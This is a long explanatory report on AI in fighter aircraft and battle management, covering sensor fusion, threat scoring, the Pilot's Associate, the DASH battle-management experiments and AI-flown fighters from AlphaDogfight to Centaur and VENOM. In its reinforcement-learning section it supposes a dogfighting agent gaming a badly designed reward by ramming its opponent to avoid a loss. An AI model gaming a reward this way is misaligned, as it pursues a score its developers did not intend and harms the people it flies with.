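Combining readings, which engineers call sensor fusion, helps because sensors have different strengths. A radar measures distance well. An infrared camera measures direction precisely but usually not distance, and a radar warning receiver can often identify the type of radar another aircraft carries. The software groups readings that appear to come from the same object and then averages them. Suppose one sensor typically gets an aircraft's position wrong by 100 metres and another by 300 metres. The standard method weights each reading by one over the square of its typical error, so the first counts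 nine times as much as the second, and the typical error of the average falls to about 95 metres.

That calculation assumes that both readings come from one aircraft. If they come from two aircraft 600 metres apart, the software will place a single aircraft 60 metres from one and 540 metres from the other, and will still calculate an error of 95 metres. Software normally does not merge readings that are too far apart, but with errors this large, a 600-metre gap is not enough to rule out a single aircraft. Sharing data between wingmen can also make the software underestimate its error. If the same radar report arrives twice by different routes and the software treats the copies as independent, the calculated error falls from 100 metres to 71, even though the second copy adds no information.

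Identification relies on clues such as the type of radar an aircraft uses, how it flies, and whether it answers a coded radio query. A missing answer doesn't prove that an aircraft is hostile, because a friendly one may have a broken transponder. In a test that Lockheed Martin (2026) calls Project Overwatch, an F-35 flew over Nevada with an AI model that sorted out ambiguous radio and radar sources and put its own identification on the pilot's display. Engineers then labelled new sources, retrained the model within minutes and loaded it for the next flight. Fast retraining helps because trained classifiers often do badly on anything missing from their training data, but it leaves little time to check whether the new version has become worse at recognising something else. The company published no error rates. The pilot still reviews the identification and is responsible for the decision, according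 to The Jerusalem Post.

A threat score usually combines what the other aircraft or missile launcher can do, what it appears to intend, and how soon it could reach the pilot. Intent is the hardest to estimate, because software can observe heading, speed and radar activity but not what the other pilot means to do. The ranking also depends on the formula used to combine the values. Suppose two fighters could fire equally soon. One is a modern type flying roughly parallel to the pilot, and the software gives it 1.0 for capability and 0.3 for intent. The other is an older type heading straight for the pilot, and it gets 0.5 and 0.7. If the software multiplies the two values, the older fighter ranks first, by 0.35 to 0.30. If it averages them, the modern one ranks first, by 0.65 to 0.60. Both formulas are reasonable, so the ranking depends partly on which one an engineer chose long before the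 flight.

To propose a response, software also needs data on the aircraft's fuel, weapons, route and orders. Without it, the software can rank every threat correctly and still suggest something impossible. Miller and Dorneich (2006) point out in *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* that planning advice cannot be valid if the sensing and fusion beneath it are poor, and that even good advice does little if it appears when the pilot has no time to absorb it.

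### Why half the alerts can be wrong

When most tracks are harmless, even a good classifier raises many false alarms. Suppose software follows 1,000 tracks, 20 of them hostile. It catches 95 percent of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. That makes 19 correct alerts and about 20 false ones. About half of its alerts are wrong, although it classifies 98 percent of all tracks correctly.

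In general, the share of alerts that are right is *hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*), where *h* is the hostile share of all tracks, *d* is the share of hostile tracks the software catches, and *f* is the share of harmless tracks it wrongly flags. Changing one value at a time has very different effects:

| Case | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 19 | 20 | 49% |
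| Software catches 99% of hostile tracks | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Software wrongly flags only 0.2% of the rest | 19 | 2 | 91% |
| 200 of the 1,000 tracks are hostile | 190 | 16 | 92% |

Reducing false flags helps a great deal here, while catching more of the hostile tracks makes little difference. The last row matters for testing because a simulated battle full of enemy aircraft makes a classifier's alerts look far more reliable than they would be on a patrol through mostly civilian traffic.

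Companies tend to advertise the share of threats their systems catch. Defense and Munitions' *Raft's agentic AI battle management capability showcased by US Air Force* credits Starsage, a battle-management system from the US company Raft, with a 99 percent success rate in identifying and responding to hostile formations in under two seconds. Without the false-alarm rate and the mix of hostile and other tracks in the test, readers cannot calculate what share of Starsage's alerts were correct.

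A second sensor can help remove false flags. If it has the same catch and false-flag rates and examines only the 39 or so flagged tracks, about 18 hostile tracks and fewer than one harmless track will remain, but one more hostile track will be missed. This works only if the two sensors' errors are unrelated. If both rely on the same transponder, a fault in it will cause both to make the same mistake.

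Crews may start to ignore unreliable alerts, as pilots did with early ground-collision warnings, or they may accept them without enough checking. Investigators linked the second error, called automation bias, to US Patriot missile batteries shooting down friendly aircraft in 2003.

### The Pilot's Associate

The United States first tried to automate most of this chain in the 1980s. The Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, jointly ran the Pilot's Associate programme, which was meant to provide a "virtual crew member" for single-seat fighters. It used expert systems, which apply rules written with the help of specialists. *Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) describes one program that assessed the outside situation, another that assessed the aircraft's own condition, two that made plans, and a fifth that handled communication with the pilot. Banks was the project's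 chief engineer at the Air Force's laboratory, and Lizza managed the project.

Development of the Pilot's Associate began in 1986, with Lockheed working on air combat and McDonnell on ground attack. Both companies paid half the cost because they hoped the work would help them win the contract for the next fighter. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes Lockheed's first major demonstration, in a simulated cockpit in March 1988. The system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and deployed flares. It needed 180 minutes of computing for a 30-minute flight. The planners had expected this and counted on faster computers, which did arrive. The Air Force was pleased enough to ask for a system that could go into aircraft within three years.

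By about 1991 it was clear that this would not happen, because of conflicts between the expert systems more than speed. Each system was designed for its own objective, so they sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. For example, an engine program might recommend less power just as the tactics program recommended more. Lockheed addressed this with a "plan and goal graph", which linked possible actions to the goals they served, so that the software could infer what the pilot was trying to do and give advice that fitted.

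The software could not recognise certain manoeuvres by other aircraft or accurately predict the resulting positions, so it could not reliably judge what an opponent was about to do. Nobody solved this second problem in time. Banks and Lizza also listed reasoning under uncertainty, modelling the pilot, and verifying such software among the areas where research had not advanced far enough.

Work on the idea continued after the programme ended, and by 2006 more than 15 major programmes in at least five countries had tried similar systems. Miller and Dorneich conservatively put the total cost at $240 million. The largest programme, the US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, made over 90 test flights, ending with a year of flights in a modified Apache helicopter. The crew could tell the system in flight that they did not intend to attack, so that it would stop trying to help them attack. Miller,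 who worked on most of these programmes, recalled that companies repeatedly made the mistake of building their parts separately and leaving joining them to the end, which rarely worked.

### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force now tests such advice one step at a time, mostly for battle managers, the staff who watch a large area and direct many aircraft. It calls the experiments Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each, several companies and an Air Force team spend about two weeks writing software alongside the people who will use it. Most of the published results come from Deb Henley of an Air Force public affairs office, so they are the Air Force's own account.

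In the first experiment, in April 2025, battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools and then through similar scenarios with the new software. The software had to work out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable toward a given object in the scenario. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that decisions took about a seventh as long on average with the software. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions as people did alone, with about the same rate of errors. The unaided runs came first, so practice may account for part of the gain in speed, but probably not most of it.

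DASH 2, held in the summer of 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon to destroy an already identified target. Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force, who took part, described it in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* is the official account.

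| | Claude's account | Official release |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the machine | About 8 seconds | Under 10 seconds |
| Time for people | 16 minutes | Not given |
| Number of options | 10, against 3 from people | 30 times as many as people |
| Quality | Not all options were viable | About as accurate as people |

The two accounts agree on speed but not on the number of options, and neither explains how the organisers counted them. According to the release, two companies also each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, which would take a person 50 minutes to review at ten seconds each. Beyond a certain number, extra options are useful only if software also discards most of them.

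Both accounts of quality can be true, because "as accurate as people" is a low standard if people often make mistakes too. In Claude's example of a bad option, the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud, where the sensor would not work. The software had not taken the weather into account. The War Zone's headline calls such errors hallucinations, although the software had not invented anything. Omissions like this are often easier to fix than invented facts, because developers can add the missing condition. In one case, according to Henley, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. But developers can add only the conditions they think of, and Claude expected that a person would have to check the options for the foreseeable future.

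In September 2025, DASH 3 moved from picking weapons to generating whole courses of action. A course of action is a proposed sequence of military steps, such as a bomber's route and the tankers and jammers that support it. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked with tools from six companies and one Air Force team. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools produced plans in under a minute, and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were valid.

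This comparison sets the best tool against typical people. Picking the best of several tools after the test inflates its score, because luck helps decide the winner. Suppose seven tools all had a true validity of 85 percent and judges examined 30 plans from each. The top scorer would get about 93 percent on average through luck alone. Henley doesn't report the other tools' results or the number of plans behind each percentage.

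Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, described further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training, with problems such as protecting a disabled Navy ship or investigating a strange radio signal. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and tools received the same 20 or so pages of documents, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers, and people under time pressure forgot some of what they had read. The company with the best tool had reformatted all the data and translated the written guidance for its software, so the tool's 97 percent reflects human preparation as well as the software.

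The test is a better measure of how experienced planners might do in a large war, when they would also face unfamiliar problems under pressure, than of how they do familiar work, which it measures poorly. The improvement on the earlier weather errors is less certain than the high score suggests, because the simulation did not fully include weather and people added effects such as closed airfields by hand. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations in DASH 3, but Ohlund considered none of the companies' tools ready for operational use.

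These were also staff tasks. A battle manager with a minute to spare can read and correct a plan, but a fighter pilot may have only seconds to do so while flying. The tools worked with a simulated battle and unclassified data, so their scores don't measure how well software fuses readings from real sensors.

### Joining the steps together in 2026

Software that scores well on each planning step can still produce many flawed plans. The Air Force's planning model has 13 steps, one of which is generating courses of action. If 97 percent of the software's outputs at each step were valid, errors were independent and nobody corrected them, only about 67 percent of finished plans would be free of error.

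An experiment in May 2026, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH), linked three tools written by different companies. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that the first tool recommended what to do about a target, the second ranked weapons or other means of doing it, and the third added the support each option would need. Software from AFRL passed data between them. Linking the tools was one of the experiment's aims, because the parts of earlier associate systems had often failed to work together.

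Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said the team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. This is one participant's estimate, and the team also had another week of practice. The data analysis was still under way when Ohlund spoke to DefenseScoop for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*. Ohlund said early trends resembled those of the previous experiments but gave no figure for how often the linked tools produced a valid plan.

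The Air Force held another DASH in July 2026, with tools for recommending actions against targets and for generating courses of action, according to its *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). In the scenario, the rules of engagement changed during the battle, which would reveal whether a tool treats them as fixed. Henley describes software that measured each run in real time, with and without the companies' tools, but the release contains no results for speed or accuracy.

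### Advice to pilots in the air

In August 2025, pilots of F-16s, F/A-18s and F-35s spoke to Starsage during a joint exercise and received the kind of information that a human battle manager normally gives them. As they checked in, Starsage compared their reports with the day's orders and announced that enough aircraft were airborne for the mission. When they later asked for a threat assessment, it gave a "picture call", a short description of the enemy formations, and reported a single group of five aircraft. A human battle manager monitored each scenario, and pilots could ask to speak to a person.

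Autonomy Global's *Fighter pilots take directions from AI in Pentagon's groundbreaking test*, which reprints a Fox News report, notes that the sensor feed was simulated. The trial therefore tested whether software could interpret a feed and talk usefully to pilots, but not whether it could build a correct picture from real radar. One reported picture call is also too little to show how often such calls are right. The attraction for pilots is that each could have a separate AI agent, whereas one human battle manager has to help several pilots at once, as Shubhi Mishra, Raft's chief executive, pointed out.

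Mishra also claimed that this technology would have prevented the 2025 collision between an airliner and a Black Hawk helicopter near Reagan National Airport. That is doubtful because, according to the same report, the helicopter's crew never heard part of a controller's instruction, which was blocked by another transmission. Messages from software using the same radio could also be blocked, however well the software analyzes the traffic.

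In April 2026 US Special Operations Command signed a four-year agreement worth up to $49.5 million with Beacon AI, a Californian company, for pilot-assistance software. The software combines data on weather, routes and the pilot's actions, and is meant to help pilots decide faster. Matt Cox, the company's chief executive, called it an "R2-D2 for pilots" in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Contract Will Give Military Pilots Access to More AI* (2026). In the 1980s people compared the Pilot's Associate to the same robot.

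Military & Aerospace Electronics' *SOCOM awards Beacon AI contract for AI pilot-assistance technology* lists a pilot assistant, a route planner and a system for crew readiness and endurance. It describes the assistance as "Level 2 and Level 3", on a scale made for self-driving cars. According to an opinion column in The Jerusalem Post, Beacon puts today's autopilots at level 1, while McDaniel's scale puts them at level 8. The word "advisory" is therefore more informative than the level number. The agreement pays for a prototype, and Army Recognition's *U.S. Special Operations Command to Deploy AI Copilot to Reduce Pilot Workload* reports that a production clause would speed up its introduction if tests succeed.

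Crews have already used a simpler AI tool in combat, during Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports how Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, described it to a Senate committee in May 2026. The tool converted top-secret intelligence about threats to a lower classification and sent it to cockpits and drone control stations in two to three seconds, instead of 20 to 30 minutes. A 25-minute delay matters because a missile launcher driving at 30 kilometres an hour can move more than 12 kilometres in that time.

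Conley said data indicated that the tool had saved "a lot of aircraft" in 60 days but gave no number. Such a count would be even harder to check than the number of Auto GCAS saves, because a crew that received a message might not have met the threat even without it. Conley said nothing to suggest that the tool ranked threats or recommended tactics; it helped by delivering existing intelligence sooner.

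### How a short list shapes the decision

A person can't read 300 options, so someone or something has to shorten the list, and doing so is part of the decision. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a computer that narrows the options to a few is only at level 3, well below action by consent. The person still approves every action, but can approve only the options left on the list.

The software in DASH 2 had to find the best weapon to destroy a target, so every option it produced was an attack. An officer who wanted to avoid the target or keep watching it would not have found either option on the list. The function in DASH 1 dealt with the wider question of what to do, and could also lead to a rescue or a resupply. In MASH, each tool worked from the previous tool's results, so an action that the first tool left out would never reach the person at the end unless someone went back to look for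 it.

Ohlund said MASH was meant to give the right commander the "highest quality menu of decisions", and compared the software to a staff officer who prepares options for a general. Staff officers do shape generals' decisions through the options they prepare. But a general can ask an officer what was left out and why, and different officers leave out different things. If every headquarters uses the same software, a flaw in its ranking will affect all of them at once.

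In the cockpit, the display can have the same effect without listing any options. Miller's *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* describes how the Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate chose which pages and symbols to show, removed clutter, and moved and zoomed the map by itself. If such software removes a track because its threat score is too low, the pilot has no reason to ask about it. A cue to fire, like those the AI agent Centaur gave the pilot of a Swedish Gripen fighter in 2025, reduces the options to a single action.

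Miller and Dorneich argued that automation may conflict with the laws of war if it reduces a person's control over the information needed to authorise force, even if that person keeps the final say. They suggested letting the user approve changes to the display, announcing changes before or after they happen, and making it quick to return to the previous view. Approving changes takes up time that the software was meant to save the pilot. For a ranked list, it would take less time to show how many options the software discarded and why.

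The published DASH results cover speed, quantity and validity, but not how often operators chose something other than the tool's first suggestion. Researchers could measure the effect of the ranking by giving different crews the same valid options in different orders. If crews tended to choose whichever option was listed first, the ranking would be determining much of the decision.

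## What have AI pilots done in fighter aircraft so far?

In August 2020 an AI agent won all five simulated dogfights against a US fighter pilot. Agents have since flown real fighters in mock combat over California and the Baltic Sea. Early agents received perfect information about the opponent, while some later ones used the aircraft's own sensors. A pilot was in the cockpit on every flight in this table.

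| Test | What the agent knew about the opponent | What the agent did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight Trials, 2020, simulator | Exact position and motion | Flew and fired a simulated gun | One pilot flew the opposing jet |
| Air Combat Evolution, 2022–2024, X-62A | Perfect information, not from live sensors | Flew dogfight manoeuvres | Safety pilots could switch the agent off |
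| Centaur, 2025, Gripen E | Sensor data, sometimes with data from the command system | Flew long-range combat manoeuvres and cued a shot | The pilot switched it on, held the trigger and could take over |
| HAVE HEAT, 2026, X-62A | Live infrared data | Flew to an intercept position | Safety pilots could switch the agent off |
| VENOM, 2026, F-16 | No opponent reported | Controlled the aircraft in flight | The pilot took off, monitored the agent and landed |

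### The simulator contest of 2020

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials to attract developers to Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme to automate air-to-air combat and build pilots' trust in the automation. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), eight teams, ranging from major defence contractors to a four-person firm, spent less than a year training agents to fly a simulated F-16. The agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat the others and then won 5–0 against an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, who flew in virtual reality.

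The set-up favoured the software. The agents had perfect state information, the exact position and motion of both aircraft at every moment. Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) points out that the organisers could give Banger only part of this. Unlike the agent, Banger could lose sight of the other jet. Lee, Breau and Erhardt wrote in Aerospace America that the agent also aimed its gun with superhuman accuracy from angles that seemed impossible. Its developers had not yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe, according to The Washington Times (2024). It could therefore press attacks that a pilot in a real training fight would have to break off.

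Five wins are also a small sample. An agent with a 55 percent chance of winning each fight would win five in a row about one time in twenty, and another pilot might have done better than Banger. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme, said the agent had consistently beaten a human pilot "in this limited environment". Even so, software had learned basic dogfight manoeuvres in months and used them well against a skilled pilot.

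### How an agent learns to fight

Heron trained its agent with reinforcement learning. Many times a second, a dogfighting agent receives a list of numbers, such as the distance to the opponent, the closing speed and the angle between the two jets. A neural network turns that list into commands for the stick and throttle. The network starts with random settings and flies badly. After each batch of simulated fights, the training program adjusts the settings slightly to make commands that led to high scores more likely. Developers normally fix the settings before a contest or flight, so the agent doesn't keep learning while it flies.

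The reward for a command may come much later, so the program scores each command by adding up all the rewards that follow, giving less weight to later ones. The total is *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …, where each *r* is the reward at one step and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions a second and shoots down its opponent 30 seconds after a clever turn. With γ at 0.99, the program counts that success at about 5 percent of its full value when it scores the turn, and with γ at 0.999, at about 74 percent. A higher γ lets the agent learn tactics that take longer to succeed, but it also makes learning less steady, because hundreds of other decisions helped to produce the same result.

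The rewards shape how the agent flies, sometimes in ways its developers did not intend. Suppose they give one point for shooting down the opponent, take one away for being shot down, and give no score for collisions. An agent that is about to lose can then raise its score from minus one to zero by ramming the other jet. The developers would have to add a large penalty for collisions, and probably a smaller one for coming too close.

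The agent also needs an opponent to train against. In self-play, it fights copies of itself, so its opponent improves at the same rate and nobody has to program one by hand. But the agent may become very good at beating its own style and get no practice against tactics its copies never try. Developers can reduce this problem by also training the agent against older versions of itself and other kinds of opponents.

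### Dogfights in a real aircraft

ACE moved from the simulator to the X-62A, the modified F-16 that later flew the Have Remy missile-evasion tests. AI agents first flew it in December 2022. DARPA (2023) reported that the team had no major problems but found differences from the simulation. ACE also used L-29 training jets to study how much pilots trust such an agent while they attend to other work.

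The team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to DefenseScoop (2024), so turning the simulator agents into ones that could fly a jet safely took a great deal of engineering. Heron's work did carry over, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Are Military Avionics Systems Ready for Artificial Intelligence?*, which traces the agent that flew Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall in the X-62A in May 2024 back to Heron. The American company Shield AI had bought Heron after the trials.

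In September 2023 the X-62A fought mock dogfights with a crewed F-16 over Edwards Air Force Base. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the safety pilots aboard never had to switch off the AI agent during the dogfights.

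If the closing speed was 1,200 miles per hour, two jets on a collision course would have covered those 2,000 feet in little more than a second, about as long as McDaniel thought an attentive pilot needs to step in. At the closest point, the safety pilots could have done little about a sudden wrong turn, so safety depended heavily on the gradual build-up and on limits engineers had set in advance. The safety pilots never used the switch, which is good evidence that their agents stayed within those limits. It doesn't show that the agents fought well, because a safety pilot has no reason to disconnect an agent that is only losing.

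Neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory said who won, as The Washington Times noted at the time. The 5–0 score from a simulator therefore cannot be checked against a score from real aircraft. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said that seeing the project as a dogfighting contest "misses the point". He fairly described dogfighting as a hard problem on which to practise testing learned software in the air, with lessons that would apply to other tasks.

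The flights continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE*. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described mock dogfights within visual range as routine for AI systems.

These agents still had an advantage over any real fighter pilot. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who led the Test Pilot School during the 2023 dogfights and later managed DARPA's follow-on programme, told Aerospace America that agents on the X-62A had "perfect" information and did not use live sensors. This affects tactics as well as accuracy. A fighter's radar mainly covers the area ahead, so a pilot who turns away from an opponent may lose track of it. An agent that always knows where the opponent is can turn away without that risk and never has to learn when to search, so its best manoeuvre could be a poor one for an aircraft that depends on radar.

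### Centaur and combat at long range

Modern fighter pilots try to win beyond visual range, where each side tracks the other with sensors, fires missiles from far away and tries to avoid the other's missiles. A missile that averages 1,000 metres a second needs 50 seconds to cover 50 kilometres. For part of that time, the aircraft that fired it usually has to keep tracking the target and sending the missile corrections, which may mean flying towards an enemy missile. Timing matters more here than tight turns. The long delay before the outcome also makes it harder for a program to learn. At ten decisions a second, a two-minute engagement contains 1,200 decisions, and even with the discount factor γ at 0.999, a success at the end adds only about 30 percent of its value to the score of the first decision.

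In 2025, Sweden tested an agent for this kind of combat on the Gripen E, its newest fighter. The German company Helsing trained the agent, called Centaur, and Saab installed it on the aircraft. Helsing (2025) says its training method, self-play reinforcement learning, provides decades of virtual experience in as little as 24 hours. Twenty years in a day would be about 7,300 times faster than real time, which requires running many simulated fights at once.

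Centaur made three flights over the Baltic Sea, the first on 28 May 2025 and the third on 3 June. Once the pilot switched it on, it controlled the aircraft's manoeuvres, though a safety pilot could take back control at any time. When it determined that it was time to shoot, it cued the pilot to fire. The pilot was therefore on the loop for manoeuvring and in the loop for firing.

In the third and most demanding flight, a real Gripen D played the enemy, and Centaur used sensor data tracking that aircraft. According to Joint Forces News' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (2025), which reprints Saab's announcement, the team varied the starting distance, the speeds and the angles between the aircraft. In some runs, the team also cut off data from the command-and-control system, which can tell a fighter what other radars have seen. Changing the starting conditions would expose an agent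 that had memorised how to fight from one favourable starting position.

Helsing claims that Centaur already has "human-level capabilities" for controlling aircraft on complex missions. Neither company published the number of engagements, how often Centaur reached a good firing position, or how often the Gripen D would have shot it down. The flights support only the narrower conclusion that a learned agent can fly a long-range engagement in a front-line type of fighter using the fighter's sensor data.

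The project took less than six months from defining the scenario to the first flight, partly because the Gripen E keeps its flight-critical software, about 10 percent of the code, separate from its tactical software. Engineers can add an agent to the tactical software without changing the code that keeps the jet stable. This separation limits the damage from a software fault, but it would not stop an agent from choosing a bad tactic that the aircraft can fly safely.

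Saab has also built its own agents. Felstead's *Saab unveils its AIFPA, working with its own AI agents* (2026) reports that they have flown on the Gripen E since 2025, while AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) gives the period as around two years. The agents have practised air combat and other tasks, such as surveying an area, denying it to an enemy and assessing bomb damage. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* confirms that one of them controlled the aircraft in beyond-visual-range scenarios.

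In October 2026 Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, said these agents were ready for operational deployment. He told journalists that the remaining delay was due to the customer, Sweden's air force and its procurement agency, which might need "months, or single digits of years" to absorb them. Saab was judging its own product and gave no success rates. Sweden had not yet put the agents into service.

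Saab also says that a new computing centre in Linköping can run a one-hour simulated flight a billion times in an hour, up from 1,200. The centre has 1,152 of Nvidia's AI processors, so each would have to simulate about 870,000 hours of flight every hour. At ten decisions per second of simulated flight, each processor would have to handle nearly nine million decisions a second. Such hardware can probably run a simple flight model that fast, but a detailed model of radar and jamming would be far slower, so the billion figure is a poor guide to how much practice an agent can get at the hardest parts of long-range combat.

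### Twenty-seven intercepts by infrared

The X-62A first flew under an agent that used a live sensor in April 2026, ten months after Centaur's flights. In the HAVE HEAT project, the Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin fitted it with a Legion Pod, a sensor that finds and tracks aircraft by their heat. The agent used the pod's data to steer the X-62A into position to intercept a T-38 training jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights. Earlier tests had mostly used simulated sensor inputs, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts*.

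An infrared sensor emits nothing, so it gives the target no warning, but it usually cannot measure distance. When a fighter and its target both fly straight, the sensor records exactly the same series of directions for a nearby target as for one twice as far away and moving twice as fast relative to the fighter. The fighter can tell the two cases apart by turning, because its turn shifts the direction of a near target more than that of a far one. An agent that relies on such a sensor may therefore have to manoeuvre to learn where its target is, as well as to reach it. Lockheed Martin does not explain how the system estimated distance in these flights.

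Ron Fehlen, who runs Skunk Works, said the AI could turn sensor data into action "effectively and reliably". The 27 intercepts are evidence of effectiveness, but judging reliability requires the number of attempts, which Lockheed Martin did not give. The company also did not report whether the T-38 tried to escape. An intercept meant reaching a suitable position, so the project did not test the decision to shoot or a fight after the jets had met.

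A radar would let the X-62A measure distance directly. The Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center is paying for a Mission Systems Upgrade to the aircraft, and Kohler's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program* describes radar and sensor integration as part of the upgrade's purpose. HAVE HEAT and a parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, which tested another company's agent and stricter safety rules, were early results of that work. Kohler reported after the April flights that the next phase includes the radar, RTX's PhantomStrike, along with more computing power and modern data links.

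### Ordinary F-16s

The X-62A is one heavily modified aircraft, so results from it may not hold for a normal fighter. VENOM, short for Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model, adapts several standard F-16s so that an AI agent can fly them. A kit connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and the pilot can change between human and AI control with a single switch. King's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* describes one physical change, an automatic throttle that lets the agent control thrust. The last of the aircraft arrived for modification in April 2025.

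The modified jets began flying in June 2026 so the team could check that they worked safely, according to the U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. In July, an agent controlled one of the jets for the first time, over Florida. The test pilot took off, handed control to the agent, and then resumed control to land. DARPA (2026) presented the flight as a step in building test equipment and reported no combat.

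These aircraft now serve DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme (AIR), the successor to ACE. The programme has cost more than $132 million and focuses on combat beyond visual range between groups of aircraft. Its agents will have to use the same sensors, radios and weapon models as a human pilot in a standard F-16, and work with the same incomplete information. Valpiani called this "a sea change" in July 2026 and said that all earlier research by DARPA and the Air Force had used some kind of simulation in place of what a pilot really experiences. HAVE HEAT was already a partial exception, although the Air Force did not announce it until August.

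Valpiani's plan follows the way people learn to fly fighters. The agents start with dogfighting and move on to one-against-one fights at growing distances, first within visual range and then beyond it. They then progress to two against two and finally four against four, which new human pilots can take one to two years to master. The plan also adds electronic warfare and simulated missiles along the way. Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, who has since taken over the programme, likewise said in Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US* that it would move from single aircraft to several.

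### Untested parts of air combat

According to DARPA's *AIR*, earlier research avoided several problems, including fully integrated sensors, larger engagements, changing conditions and deception. Of these, the published flights have begun to address only sensors. They show that learned agents can manoeuvre a fighter hard and safely near another aircraft, and can do at least some useful manoeuvring using real sensor data. This goes well beyond the 2020 contest. On manoeuvring, the flights have largely answered Lee, Breau and Erhardt's doubt that a simulator could prepare an agent for the complexity of real air combat.

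Their wider point, that real combat has many grey areas, still stands. In each published test, the organisers supplied the opposing aircraft, so the agent never had to decide whether the F-16, Gripen D or T-38 was hostile. Lockheed Martin's Project Overwatch tested identification separately, on an F-35. Misidentifying an aircraft would also be more serious than a manoeuvring error, because even an agent that flies perfectly would then attack an airliner or a friendly aircraft.

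The problem grows quickly as aircraft are added. A one-against-one fight has a single pair of opponents, while four against four has 16. If each of four fighters picks one of four targets, there are 256 possible assignments, even before considering timing, missiles or fuel. Training also becomes harder because, when a team wins, the program has to work out which aircraft's decisions deserve the reward. A jet that distracted two enemies without firing may deserve most of it. The aircraft also have to coordinate by radio, which the enemy may block.

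In the Gripen tests, the team cut off the command data, which is one possible effect of interference. False data is harder to handle than lost data, because software can detect a lost feed and switch to other sensors. A jammer that deceives a radar tries to create a convincing track in the wrong place, and an agent trained on accurate data may treat it as real and chase it. Developers can add false tracks to the simulation, but they have to guess what an enemy's equipment will do. One of AIR's two technical goals is to build models that represent their own uncertainty and improve with more data. Such a model might give a range of likely positions for an enemy aircraft instead of a single point, and an agent could then learn to fly in a way that works for most of those positions.

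Finally, the tests were short, prepared engagements. People chose the airspace, set the starting positions, switched on the agent and decided when a run was over. A complete mission includes long stretches without firing and requires decisions about whether to fight at all, when to save fuel or missiles, whether to abandon the task and how to bring a damaged aircraft home. On all of these flights, someone in the cockpit could make those decisions.

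## How much do uncrewed wingmen decide for themselves?

A Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) has no cockpit, so software or a remote person must make the decisions that a pilot aboard would make. The US Air Force is testing two types. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A first flew on 31 October 2025. Software can fly both types from take-off to landing, while people choose the tasks and set the limits. The Air Force promises that a person will make every decision to release a weapon, but its statements leave some doubt about how far in advance that person may decide.

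Both companies call their aircraft semi-autonomous. Anduril means that nobody flies the aircraft with a stick and throttle, but an operator monitors it and can direct it at the push of a button, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril's CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Anduril Completes First Semi-Autonomous Flight of CCA Prototype* reports that Anduril describes this operator as "on the loop" but not in it. That description applies to flying; for weapons, the Air Force's stated policy puts a person in the loop.

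### Software the Air Force can swap

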